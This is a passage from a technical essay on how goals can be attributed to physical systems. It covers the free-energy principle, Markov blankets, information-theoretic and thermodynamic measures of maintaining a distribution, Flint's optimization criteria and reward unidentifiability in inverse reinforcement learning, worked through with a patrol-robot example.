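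The assumption has some empirical support for brains. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, review growing evidence that a random process in a non-equilibrium steady state approximates neural activity well. Several studies they cover found that brain activity is less reversible in time during mental tasks than at rest, and more reversible in sleep and under anaesthesia. These results concern the circulating part of the flow and don't show whether the brain's probable states are the ones its owner wants.

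Friston and colleagues accept that the principle is almost a tautology. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody can refute but which helps to predict the path of a particular ball. On their view, only the specific models that researchers build with the principle can be wrong. This reply is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it weakens the link to goals. If every system with a steady state has preferences by definition, then saying that a system has preferences adds nothing to saying that it has a steady state.

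For example, Friston and colleagues demonstrate lifelike behaviour with a simulated arm whose movements look like handwriting. They wrote the model of movement that the arm then fulfilled, rather than deriving its preferences from a steady state.

Friston and colleagues also admit that most of their argument applies to candle flames as well as to people. They suggest that living things differ because they are "precise particles", large enough for the noise in their own motion to average out, so that they respond predictably to their surroundings. But something can be predictable without having a goal, and they place the motion of heavenly bodies at the low-noise end of the same scale.

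### Things that grow and age

A child's body temperature returns to the same range every day, but her height never returns to last year's value. Over a whole life, a mortal animal's only steady state is death.

One answer is that the density has to be constant only over a particular timescale. This works for variables that settle quickly, such as body temperature over a month, for the same reason that quasi-stationary distributions work when a system settles much faster than it fails. But it leaves open who chooses the timescale, and the choice changes which states count as characteristic. Lying still in the dark is characteristic of a sleeper over one night but not over a year.

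Friston and colleagues also offer a version that needs no steady state. It assigns probabilities to whole paths from a given starting state, so it can describe growth and ageing. But the most probable path is, leaving aside a correction term, the one the system would take without noise. A dying man's most probable path includes dying, so if probable paths are preferred paths, he prefers to die, just as a child prefers to grow up. This version also gives up the idea of a regime the system keeps returning to.

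### Which systems have a blanket

The argument about belief depends on a Markov blanket, which is harder to obtain than it looks. Suppose the outdoor temperature drives a thermometer, which drives a dial that smooths the thermometer's readings. All three fluctuate with the same amount of noise and return to their averages at the same rate. The temperature affects the dial only through the thermometer, so the thermometer seems to be a blanket between them.

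In the steady state, the current thermometer reading does not quite make the dial and the weather independent. Given that reading, they still have a correlation of about −0.04, because the dial carries traces of earlier readings. If the dial is high while the thermometer reads normal, the reading has probably just fallen, which suggests that it is cold outside. An observer who knows the thermometer's whole history learns nothing more about the weather from the dial, which is an advantage of the version defined over paths.

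Friston and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring, among other things, that the circulating flow not link the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones. This simple chain does not meet that requirement. They also say their argument applies directly only to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones.

Other critics object that many systems appear to have many blankets, or that the definition does not fit things that exchange matter with their surroundings, such as flames and organisms. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reviews these objections and, to address them, proposes a method for finding blankets whose boundaries can move.

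Chemical spots that grow and divide are a useful test because researchers can simulate them completely. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports that conditioning on any of the boundary variables it tried did not make the inside and outside of a spot independent. Conditioning on the chemical concentration at the boundary removed only part of the dependence. Researchers could still compute a free energy that followed the spots' life cycle, but a simple descriptive measure followed it too, partly because both depend on a spot's size. The study attributes the pattern to well-behaved chemistry rather than inference. It covers one model in one range of settings, so a Markov blanket might exist in other systems or for variables it did not try.

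### What is usual and what is wanted

Even a system that satisfies every condition may not prefer the states it usually occupies. For example, a patient's temperature might stay around 38.5 degrees for months, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This is a steady state, and the body works to maintain it. Treating it as preferences makes 38.5 degrees the best temperature. A healthy 37 degrees is five standard deviations away and has 18 bits more surprisal than 38.5, so recovery would count as one of the worst outcomes for the patient, who presumably wants to recover.

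A defender can measure over a longer period. For someone who has been healthy for forty years, six months of fever are about 1% of life, so 37 degrees is again the characteristic state. This fails for long illnesses. If the fever began at age 20 and the patient is now 60, they have spent twice as long with the fever as without it, so the fever is the characteristic state even over their whole life.

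The density could instead come from healthy members of the species, perhaps on the grounds that evolution shaped the body to stay near 37 degrees. That gives the right answer for fever, but the preference no longer comes from the patient's own statistics. Someone has to decide whose bodies to include, and leaving out the sick ones already assumes that health is preferable.

People also don't want things in proportion to how often they happen. A mountaineer may spend ten minutes of her life on the summit she has trained for years to reach. Active inference can represent her goal with a shaped preference that gives the summit a high probability at the right moment, but nobody could infer that preference from how much time she spends in each state.

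The difficulty disappears if $P^*$ is separate from the steady state, as it is in the planning agents of Torresan and colleagues. The patient's preferred distribution can then be centred on 37 degrees while the actual one is centred on 38.5. The divergence between them, 18 bits if both have the same spread, measures how far the body is from what the patient wants. If the preferred distribution is taken from the steady state itself, this divergence is always zero, whether the system is the feverish patient, the heated room or the patrol robot that nobody controls.

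## Measuring how strongly a distribution is maintained

To measure how much a system's control achieves, we need to compare its actual statistics with those it would have without the control, not with its preferred statistics. The distribution without control is called the reference distribution. For the patrol robot, it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

### Scoring a single outcome

An early proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), scores single outcomes. The score is based on a preference ordering over outcomes and the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. If p is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, the score is log₂(1/p) bits. For example, achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/4 (*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, 2023).

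Suppose we prefer shifts in which the patrol robot divides its time more evenly. An exactly equal split is the best possible, so its score depends only on how likely the uncontrolled robot is to achieve one by luck. On a 3-step shift that probability is 4.8%, which gives 4.4 bits. An equal split scores 27 bits on a 30-step shift and 230 bits on a 300-step shift.

The robot behaves the same way throughout, but its total score grows with the length of the shift. Over an endless run, every regime that differs from the reference has an infinite total, even one that spends 79% of its time in A instead of 80%, so the total can't be used to rank long-run regimes. Dividing by the number of steps gives 1.46, 0.91 and 0.77 bits per step for the three shifts, and this rate converges as the shift gets longer.

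### Bits per step

Sanov's theorem gives the limit. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, state it for a sequence of independent draws, each with probability $p_i$ of giving the value $i$. The probability that the shares over $n$ draws come out as $l$ is approximately

$$2^{-nD(l\|p)},$$

where $D(l\|p)$ is the KL divergence of the shares from the reference. For the patrol, one can check it by counting. Any particular run with equal shares has probability $(0.8\times0.1\times0.1)^{n/3}=0.2^n$, and there are about $3^n$ such runs, ignoring a factor that shrinks only like $1/n$. The total probability is therefore about $0.6^n$. Since $\log_2(1/0.6)=0.737$, equal thirds cost 0.737 bits per step, or about 74 bits over 100 steps. Always being in B has probability $0.1^n$ and costs 3.32 bits per step, while always being in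 A costs 0.32.

Burenev and colleagues use the theorem to study fluctuations in physical systems. Using the rate to measure how strongly a system maintains a regime goes beyond their work. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a similar measure, the relative entropy between the outcomes an action produces and the default outcomes.

A robot that stands still in B scores four and a half times as high as one that patrols. This makes sense if the score measures departure from the reference, but the score would be a poor measure of skill, since a robot with working brakes can easily stand still.

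Real goals usually have some tolerance. Suppose the robot only has to spend between 30% and 37% of its time in each room. Many combinations of shares then count as success, and Burenev and colleagues show that the most likely one determines the rate, because the others are negligibly rare over a long run. Here the most likely combination is 37% in A and 31.5% in each of the other two rooms, which gives a rate of 0.63 bits per step.

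These scores also ignore the order of the visits. *A formal view on 2.5 large deviations and fluctuation relations* (2014) recounts that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan distinguished three levels for measuring how improbable a long run is. The highest level considers the whole pattern of the sequence, and the rate is the relative entropy per unit of time between the two processes. The random patrol's rate at this level is still 0.737 bits per step. The clockwise patrol's rate is 2.32, because its first room determines every later move, and each move has a typical probability of 0.2 under the reference.

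### References with memory

The uncontrolled robot picks its room afresh at every step, but most systems have some inertia. Donsker and Varadhan extended Sanov's result to Markov chains in the 1970s. If $\Pi$ is the matrix of the reference's transition probabilities, the rate for shares $l$ is

$$I(l)=\max_{u>0}\sum_i l_i\log_2\frac{u_i}{(u\Pi)_i},$$

where $u$ is any list of positive weights on the states and $u\Pi$ is the list that one step of the reference turns it into. The rate is zero only for the reference's own stationary distribution.

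Suppose the uncontrolled robot stays where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws a room with the old probabilities. Its long-run shares are still (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the formula now gives a rate of 0.034 bits per step for equal thirds, about 22 times less than before. One reason is that the robot makes only a tenth as many draws, so it needs fewer unlikely draws to reach equal thirds. The lengths of its stays also vary, and a few long stays in B and C are enough to bring the shares to equal thirds. Burenev and colleagues describe the same effect in a chain with two states, where lopsided shares become more likely if each state tends to repeat and rarer if the states tend to alternate.

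*From level 2.5 to level 2 large deviations* (Bertini, Faggionato and Gabrielli, 2012) derives the continuous-time version from a joint result about the shares of time spent in each state and the flows between states. The rate can therefore be written as a minimum as well as a maximum. The rate for a set of shares is the lowest joint rate among all the patterns of moves that produce those shares.

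### The same cost in reinforcement learning

Average-reward soft actor-critic penalizes departures from a default policy, and the average penalty is the KL divergence from that policy. If the default policy is the uncontrolled robot's, this average measures, in bits per step, how far the agent departs from uncontrolled behavior to maintain its long-run state distribution.

For example, suppose a step in A gives a reward of 0, a step in B or C gives 3, and each bit reduces the reward by 1. A robot that always sits in B gets a net reward of 3 − 3.32 = −0.32 per step. The uncontrolled robot gets 0.6, with no reduction. The random patrol gets 2 − 0.737 ≈ 1.26, the highest possible net reward.

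*EVAL* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that finds this optimum from a matrix. The matrix contains the default transition probabilities, each multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward. Multiplying the matrix by itself many times adds up all possible runs, each weighted by its default probability and total reward. In the long run, this sum grows at each step by a factor equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The optimal net rate is the logarithm of that eigenvalue divided by $\beta$. In the example, the weights are $2^0=1$ for A and $2^3=8$ for B and C, so the eigenvalue is $0.8\times1+0.1\times8+0.1\times8=2.4$, and $\log_2 2.4=1.26$. All three terms are 0.8, so the optimal policy picks each room equally often. Burenev and colleagues calculate the rates for Markov chains from the same kind of matrix.

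The method is exact only if the agent's action determines the next state. In the patrol example with the jammed door, the matrix would treat whether the door jams as something the robot could also change by accepting a penalty. Adamczyk and colleagues therefore restrict their algorithm to deterministic transitions. They test it on three small control problems. In one test, a version trained on episodes of at most 500 steps consistently kept a pole balanced for 100,000 steps.

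### Choosing the reference

Gas that fills its box evenly has a very stable distribution, but it would have that distribution anyway, so it scores zero and maintains nothing in this sense. The uncontrolled robot also scores zero against its own shares. The score therefore distinguishes the uncontrolled robot from the patrol, which the size of a target set could not do.

The result depends on what "without control" means. For a robot, there are at least three reasonable answers:

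- Someone removes the patrol program but leaves everything else running, so the reference is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the patrol costs 0.737 bits per step.
- Someone replaces the program with one that picks rooms at random with equal probability. The patrol then costs nothing, and the previously uncontrolled robot costs 0.66 bits per step.
- Someone switches off the motors while the robot is in A. The reference then never leaves A, and any patrol has an infinite cost.

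Yudkowsky's simplest version counts all outcomes equally, which amounts to the second answer for single rooms. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that working out the default distribution is the whole problem. Finding a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so a score that gives the person in the desert more credit already depends on knowing how likely tacos are in each place.

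Another commenter objects that the score falls as the observer learns more. Someone who knew exactly how a program worked would never be surprised by its output and so would never count it as an optimizer. A defender replies that the probabilities are conditional on there being no optimizer, whatever the observer believes. That reply works for the patrol, where anyone could measure the uncontrolled robot's shares by removing the program. It helps less with an animal, because nobody can remove its control while leaving the rest of it intact.

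### How quickly the statistics recover

A second measure of strength is how quickly a system returns to its regime after a disturbance. The effect of any disturbance on a lifetime average eventually fades, so it is better to disturb many copies of the system and track the probabilities of the states afterwards.

In a Markov chain that settles down, the gap between these probabilities and the stationary ones eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. That factor is the size of the transition matrix's second largest eigenvalue. The random patrol recovers in a single step, because its next room doesn't depend on its current one. The robot that moves to the next room with probability 1/1,000 needs about 460 steps to close half the gap. Both spend equal time in each room in the long run, so both score 0.737 bits per step against the same reference.

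The clockwise patrol never recovers by this standard, because if someone moves the robot one room ahead, it stays ahead of schedule forever. The move doesn't change the long-run share of time the robot spends in each room.

Recovery speed can help in choosing a discount factor. Adamczyk and colleagues use the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of their matrix to estimate how long the optimal behaviour takes to settle, and so how far ahead a discounted agent needs to look. In their grid-world experiment, raising the discount factor beyond the value estimated from this gap brought little further improvement.

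Physics also limits how quickly a system can recover its distribution. For systems with two states, *Speed limit, dissipation bound and dissipation-time trade-off in thermal relaxation processes* (2023) gives a minimum time for getting from one distribution to another. This minimum is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, divided by the total rate of transitions, so a system that rarely changes state cannot recover quickly.

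A distribution can recover quickly without being controlled. Gas squeezed into a corner of its box spreads out again within moments of release, although it scores zero bits.

### The energy a regime needs

Yudkowsky points out that setting a switch to 1 when its position is unknown means getting rid of one bit of entropy somewhere, for instance as waste heat. If nothing disturbs the switch, this has to happen only once. A warm environment constantly disturbs a small system, so keeping the system in an unusual distribution takes energy continuously.

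Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, calculate the least energy this takes. They assume a system that would settle into a thermal equilibrium $p^{\text{eq}}$ by itself, and a controller that adds driven transitions between its states without changing their energies. To hold the distribution $p^*$, the system and controller together must dissipate at least

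$$-\frac{d}{dt}D\big(p(t)\,\|\,p^{\text{eq}}\big)\quad\text{at } p(t)=p^*,$$

which is the rate at which the divergence from equilibrium would begin to fall if someone switched off the control. The system's natural transitions continue whatever the controller does, and on average they dissipate free energy by pulling the system back towards equilibrium. The controller's own transitions can only add to the total. The minimum is reached when they are much faster than the natural ones and every driven move is as frequent as its reverse. A clockwise patrol cannot reach it, because its moves have no reverses.

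Suppose the patrol robot is a molecule that moves among three sites, and heat makes it redraw its site with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) once per unit of time on average. Keeping the probability of each site at one third requires at least 1.40 bits per unit of time. Each bit takes about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature, which is negligible compared with the energy a real robot's motors use.

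Maintaining a distribution inside a cell can take a lot of energy. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that confining a small protein to a cube one micrometre wide, without walls or attractive forces, would use about 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per second. That is between 1 and 100 times the heat that fast-growing microbes give off per protein. They also find that the energy use needed to keep a system in one chosen state grows with the logarithm of the required reliability, so each tenfold reduction in errors increases it by about the same amount. *The Preservation Tradeoff* (2026) gives a similar scaling, with the log-odds of being in the correct state.

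The bound depends on what the controller may do. If it can change the energies of the states, it can make the target distribution the new equilibrium, which then persists without further entropy production after the one-time change. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extends the result to other kinds of control. The same minimum applies to a separate feedback device. If the controller adds new states, the minimum is multiplied by the fraction of time the system still spends in the original ones. In a chemical system, the controller can in principle change the distribution of the total number of molecules without producing entropy, if the natural reactions conserve that number.

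A later bound drops the assumption that the undisturbed system is in equilibrium. *Dependence of integrated, instantaneous, and fluctuating entropy production on the initial state* (2021) considers a system in contact with several reservoirs, such as a hot and a cold one, and compares its steady state with the state that dissipates least. The steady state's dissipation rate must be at least the rate at which the relative entropy between the two states falls as the least-dissipating state evolves toward the steady state.

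### When the three measures disagree

The measures agree for a particle that would diffuse freely without a controller, which keeps it near a point in a Gaussian distribution with variance $V$. With the noise and push of the heated room, maintaining $V = 1$ corresponds to an improbability of 0.18 bits per hour and a dissipation of at least 0.72 bits per hour, and half of any displacement disappears in 1.4 hours. Halving the variance doubles the improbability, the minimum dissipation and the control effort, and halves the recovery time.

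If a spring replaces the controller and exerts the same push, the particle has the same distribution and recovers just as quickly. Measured against a freely diffusing particle, it also scores the same 0.18 bits per hour. But the spring needs no energy supply, because it changes how the particle's energy depends on its position and so makes the distribution an equilibrium. An observer who regards the spring as part of the undisturbed system would use the particle on its spring as the reference and get a score of zero.

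Improbability and the energy needed for control differ most for regimes that allow no exceptions. For the molecule with three sites, staying in A forever is not very improbable, since the molecule would spend 80% of its time there anyway. Yet holding it there with perfect reliability takes unlimited energy. The improbability measures how unlikely it is that heat never knocks the molecule out of A. A controller can't rely on that happening, so it has to drive the molecule back whenever heat knocks it out, and the less time the molecule may spend elsewhere, the harder the controller has to drive it.

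## Attributing goals to systems that settle into a pattern

Improbability, recovery speed and energy use measure how strongly a system maintains a distribution already chosen as its goal. An observer of an unfamiliar system first has to decide whether it has a goal, and which one. The answer can depend on whether the observer looks for a region of states that the system enters or a long-run pattern that it maintains.

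### Two tests on the same systems

A system passes the region test, which is Flint's definition, if it tends to move from a broad basin into a much smaller set of target states, and still does so after a disturbance. It passes the regime test if its time averages settle to the same values from a broad set of starting states, and return to them after a disturbance. The regime test doesn't require the system to end up in a smaller set of states.

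| System | Region test | Regime test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Passes | Passes |
| Room with a thermostat | Passes if rare lapses don't count | Passes |
| Satellite without thrusters | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite that corrects its orbit | Passes | Passes |
| Billiard balls slowing to a stop (positions) | Fails | Fails |
| Water in a capped bottle | Fails | Passes |
| Gas in a box | Fails | Passes |
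| Random patrol | Fails | Passes |
| Uncontrolled patrol robot | Fails | Passes |

The satellite has two rows because Flint treats it in two ways. In *The ground of optimization*, he first denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system, since a nudge puts it in a different orbit and it has no tendency to go back. Later he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which he describes as a system that stably loops through states in its target set. The same satellite can't fit both descriptions. A stable limit cycle draws in the trajectories around it, while an ideal satellite is surrounded by other closed orbits and stays in whichever one it is nudged into. Flint's first claim is therefore right for a satellite without thrusters, which also fails the regime test because a nudge permanently changes its average height. A satellite with thrusters that fire whenever it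 drifts does have a limit cycle.

Flint also rejects billiard balls, because moving a ball while it is rolling changes the positions in which the balls come to rest. But the balls always end up at rest, and states in which nothing moves are a vanishing fraction of all the combinations of position and velocity. Flint accepts a tree as an optimizing system even though cutting off a branch changes its final shape, so he has no obvious reason to refuse "everything at rest" as the target of the balls. Under the regime test, the long-run average speed is zero from every start, but the average position of the red ball depends on the start. An observer therefore has to name the quantity before giving a verdict under either test.

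The tests disagree about the water and the gas because only one of them has a smallness condition. That condition excludes gas in a box for the same reason it excludes the universe. Without it, equilibrium looks like a target. *Attractors*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, describes the equilibrium state as an attractor to which all other states converge, much as a pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts.

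### Are ergodic systems excluded?

*Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, says that optimization is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems, whose trajectories all spread out. This would explain such failures. Dovetail adds that the laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, yet we regularly see what looks like optimization in these systems, so optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory.

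The measure with all its weight at the bottom of the valley is ergodic, yet nothing there spreads out, so ergodicity alone can't be the obstacle. The remark makes sense only for systems whose trajectories visit every part of the state space, but a trajectory can do that very unevenly. In the model of the heated room with a variance of 0.26, the temperature eventually reaches every value, including 5 degrees and 40, but it is outside the range from 18 to 22 degrees for about 47 minutes a year.

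The remark does hold for a closed mechanical system whose long-run distribution is spread evenly by volume. A trajectory in such a system spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume, so any visit to a small target is temporary, as with the house in Flint's sealed chamber. The heated room, by contrast, draws energy from outside, so it can keep up its uneven pattern for as long as the supply lasts.

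### Regions in the space of distributions

Those who define goals as regions of state space can respond by treating the distribution over rooms as the state, as Shen and colleagues do. A regime is then a single point in the space of distributions, and Flint's definition applies in that space.

Consider a patrol that never stays put. At every step it flips a coin and goes to one of the other two rooms. If it starts in A, its distribution over the rooms changes like this:

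$$(1,0,0)\to\left(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)\to\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right)\to\left(\tfrac14,\tfrac38,\tfrac38\right)\to\cdots$$

The probability that the robot is in A differs from one third by 2/3, then 1/3, 1/6 and 1/12. The difference halves at every step and is below 0.001 after ten steps. All of Flint's conditions hold. The basin is the set of all distributions over the three rooms, the target is the distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and if someone puts the robot back in A, the distribution converges to the target again. The random patrol, which may also stay where it is, reaches the target in one step.

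A probability distribution over a system's states can legitimately be treated as a state itself, with its own law of motion. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, the philosopher Butterfield (2012) asks when the behaviour of a system's detailed states gives rise to a definite rule for some coarser description of it. Often it doesn't, because two detailed states that share a coarse description can evolve into states that don't. But he also gives an example where it does. A particle in a liquid follows a different random path each time, because different atoms hit it, yet the probability density of its position evolves by a deterministic equation. Butterfield stresses that this determinism doesn't come from using a description so vague that almost anything fits it.

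The drawback is that almost any random system passes this test. Suppose that, from each of a system's $n$ states, the probability of moving to any given state in one step is at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. After one step, any two starting distributions have at least a share $n\varepsilon$ of their probability in common. Each step multiplies the gap between them by at most $1-n\varepsilon$, so all starting distributions converge to the same one. The argument extends to every finite chain that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, since grouping enough steps together makes all the probabilities positive. Such chains are called mixing.

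The uncontrolled robot is one of them, and so is a simple model of gas in which molecules hop at random between compartments of the box. Another is a pack of cards that somebody keeps shuffling, whose distribution converges to equal probability for every order. All three now have a target of one point and a basin of every possible distribution, so the smallness condition, which previously excluded the gas, no longer rules out any of them. The clockwise patrol does not qualify, because its distribution at any one moment never converges.

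Restoring the smallness condition by requiring the target distribution to concentrate on few states would rank the two robots the wrong way round, because the patrol spreads its time more evenly than the uncontrolled robot does. Comparing each robot with a reference distribution, in bits per step, does separate them, but the verdict then depends on what the system would have done otherwise and no longer on the size of its target. Extending the region account to distributions therefore lets it describe the patrol correctly but not distinguish it from a gas.

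### What counts as failure and success

The choice of test also changes how an observer interprets a single event. Suppose the heated room is at 18.5 degrees one morning. If the goal is to be in the band from 19 to 21, the system has left its target and the observer should look for what went wrong. If the goal is the regime, nothing has gone wrong, because the room with a variance of 0.26 is below 18.5 degrees for about 14 hours in an average year. A whole year without such a reading would be evidence against the regime, because it would suggest that someone had installed a tighter controller.

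A system with this kind of goal also can't stop once it reaches the target pattern. Builders can stop when the house is finished, but a watchman who aims to divide his time equally among the corridors abandons that goal if he goes home at 3 a.m., even if he has divided his time equally until then.

For some quantities, leaving the acceptable range even briefly is a failure. Principia Cybernetica Web describes a goal as a set of acceptable states, which a system defines by keeping essential variables within limits that allow it to survive. Its example is a person's body temperature, which has to stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees. A good average over the rest of the year can't make up for an hour at 45. A person therefore seems to have both kinds of goal, a region that the body must not leave and a typical pattern inside it.

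A whole regime also specifies more than anyone is likely to want. If the room's goal is its exact distribution, the goal includes those 14 hours below 18.5 degrees. It is more natural to treat the goal as a condition on the distribution, such as being in the band at least 95% of the time, and the chilly mornings as a by-product. But any distribution satisfies many conditions, so the observer has to say which one is the goal.

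### Time scales and tolerances

An observer might claim that, in the long run, a robot spends a third of its time in each of states A, B and C. If the robot then stays in A for ten million steps, the observer can correctly reply that those steps don't affect the limit. Similarly, no finite sequence of initial steps can rule out success at an absolute liveness goal. Nobody could therefore check a claim that is only about the limit.

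To make a goal defined as a long-run average checkable, the observer has to add a time scale and a tolerance. For example, the goal could be that the robot spends between 23% and 43% of its time in each room on any 300-step shift. The random patrol fails this on fewer than one shift in a thousand. The uncontrolled robot fails practically every time because it spends about 80% of each shift in room A, so one shift is enough to tell them apart.

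The robot that moves on with probability 1/1,000 at each step has exactly the same limit as the random patrol, but on most shifts it never leaves the room it started in. To meet the 23% to 43% condition about as reliably as the random patrol, it needs shifts a thousand times as long, or 300,000 steps. We can't say whether it "keeps up an even patrol" until someone specifies the length of a shift.

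One way to choose a tolerance is to measure how far a system strays from its typical state when nothing disturbs it. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, using Lenia, a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1 that all update by one rule. Certain patterns in Lenia, which researchers call creatures, hold together while they travel across the grid. A creature never looks exactly the same twice, so Cool and colleagues took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature, computed a typical profile of its cell values, and recorded the greatest distance of any snapshot from that profile. After a disturbance, they counted the creature as recovered once its distance from the profile, averaged over five consecutive frames, was below that maximum.

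The tolerance thus comes from how much the creature varies when left alone, which is better than an arbitrary number chosen by the observer. The method suits Lenia, whose rule has no randomness. In a noisy system like the heated room, the largest deviation keeps growing as the record gets longer, so a percentile would be safer. Either way, the observer still decides how to set the tolerance, and with a wide enough tolerance every system would count as maintaining every pattern.

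### Many rewards for one regime

Even a perfectly measured regime doesn't determine the goal behind it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many rewards may fit one observed policy, and gives several reasons. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Two rewards that differ in substance can also share an optimal policy.

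For agents that also earn a bonus for acting unpredictably, as in soft actor-critic, there is an exact formula. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it for tasks of fixed length. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $\nu$ of state and time that is zero at the end. The policy is optimal, with $\nu$ as its value function, for exactly one reward:

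$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

Since $\nu$ is otherwise free, each choice of it gives a reward. For the random patrol, with logarithms in bits and no discounting, setting $\nu$ to zero gives a reward of $-1.58$ for every move. If $\nu$ is instead 5 in room A until the final step, and zero otherwise, then going from A to another room earns 3.42 and entering A from another room earns $-6.58$. An observer who saw only this reward would conclude that the robot's goal is to avoid room A. Yet both rewards produce the same behaviour, because the robot enters A as often as it leaves, give or take one visit, so the extra fives cancel.

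*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that leave a task's optimal policies unchanged. Adding terms that cancel along a trajectory is only one family of such changes. The paper also describes the usual response when several rewards fit the data, which is to add assumptions until only one does. The chosen reward then depends partly on those assumptions.

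Without the bonus, any reward that makes the random patrol optimal also makes every other policy optimal. An observer who assumes that all goals are ordinary rewards must conclude that an agent patrolling at random has no preference among policies. Many rewards would explain the clockwise patrol, including one for clockwise moves and one for completed rounds, so the same observer can't tell which of them is the agent's goal.

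Observing a robot for longer in the same building won't help us tell which goal it has, but observing it in a different building may. Suppose one designer rewards a robot for completing rounds of three rooms, another rewards a robot for spending equal time in each room, and both robots happen to walk clockwise. If a door starts to jam, the first robot ends up spending more than a third of its time in room B, while the second adds waiting steps to keep its time equally divided.

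*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that one agent's policy determines the reward only up to an arbitrary value function, but that two agents with the same reward and different dynamics, or different discount rates, can determine it. In one of the paper's examples, each agent's policy confines the reward's unknown coefficients to a line. The reward is the point where the two lines cross, but if they are parallel, the second agent's policy doesn't help identify it. So an observer needs a change of surroundings to which agents with different goals would respond differently.

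### Separating goals from mere settling

Gas and the patrol both pass the regime test, but most people would say that only the patrol has a goal. Researchers have proposed several further conditions that might separate systems that have goals from those that don't.

Flint chooses recovery from disturbance, which he treats as a matter of degree, asking how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb. A ball in a valley rolls back after a push, but a barrier across the slope stops it. If a robot can lift the ball over the barrier, the combined system counts as more robust. This criterion excludes the satellite without thrusters and ranks the thermostat above a house with thick walls. It does not exclude gas, which is about as robust as anything can be, since it fills its box again after someone squeezes it, stirs it or puts a chair in the way.

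Recovery can also be partial. Cool and colleagues put four kinds of Lenia creature into ten environments with hidden regions, from which a creature's cells could get no information, and started each creature facing in each of 360 directions. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. Contact with a hidden region distorted these creatures, which then regained their shape but often not their heading. Large turns happened only during long, distorted recoveries, close to the point where the creature would have died. The fourth kind was too fragile to turn in time and usually died. Cool and colleagues suggest that the creature's goal may be to preserve its shape, and that it can steer because everything else about it is free to change. Their evidence is limited to four kinds of creature and one type of disturbance, but it shows that a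 claim that a system recovers is incomplete unless it specifies which properties are recovered.

Another of Flint's measures is retargetability, which is whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place. Flint puts the tree in between, because retargeting it would require editing the genes in all its cells. The thermostat and the patrol score high on this measure, and gas scores low. But retargetability concerns how easy the mechanism is to edit, and a heating system permanently set to 20 degrees at the factory controls the room just as well as one with a dial. And if a default program causes the uncontrolled robot's drift, changing three numbers in that program retargets the robot too.

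Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, draws on thermodynamics to define a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. He argues that this definition accounts for the features people have used to recognize goals, such as reaching the same end from different starts, persisting despite obstacles and correcting errors by negative feedback. He aims to do this without appealing to conscious intention or to causes that work backwards in time. According to Cool and colleagues, he adds the far-from-equilibrium condition because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't match our intuitive idea of goal-directedness.

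The condition excludes the ball, the bottle and the gas. Cool and colleagues object that it also excludes their creatures, since Lenia has no overt energy variable, and that it could exclude other systems whose use of energy is unusual or hard to see, however rich their behaviour. They would rather place balls, creatures and people on one scale, according to the structure of their attractors and basins, though they leave open whether such a measure is possible. The condition also fails to exclude the uncontrolled robot, which is far from equilibrium because it runs its motors off a battery as it drifts around the building, and which has an attractor among distributions.

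Some theorists also require that the pattern help sustain the system. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas note that self-organizing processes tend to undermine themselves, as a whirlpool does when it drains the water it depends on. They describe how two such processes can be linked so that each supplies the conditions that hold the other in check. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also ground goals in self-maintenance, and treat them as transient attractors in an organism's sensing and moving. They want norms that make error possible, which the bare regime view lacks. If a system's goal is whatever it settles into, it can't settle into the wrong thing, and the same problem arose in reading a patient's steady fever as a preference.

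This condition implies that artefacts have no goals. A thermostat keeps the occupants warm, but this does nothing for the thermostat. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, which presents a research project at a Brussels university centre, takes a middle position in which survival is the primary goal and keeping a room's temperature constant is one of many subordinate goals. That seems reasonable if the thermostat's goal belongs to the household that installed it.

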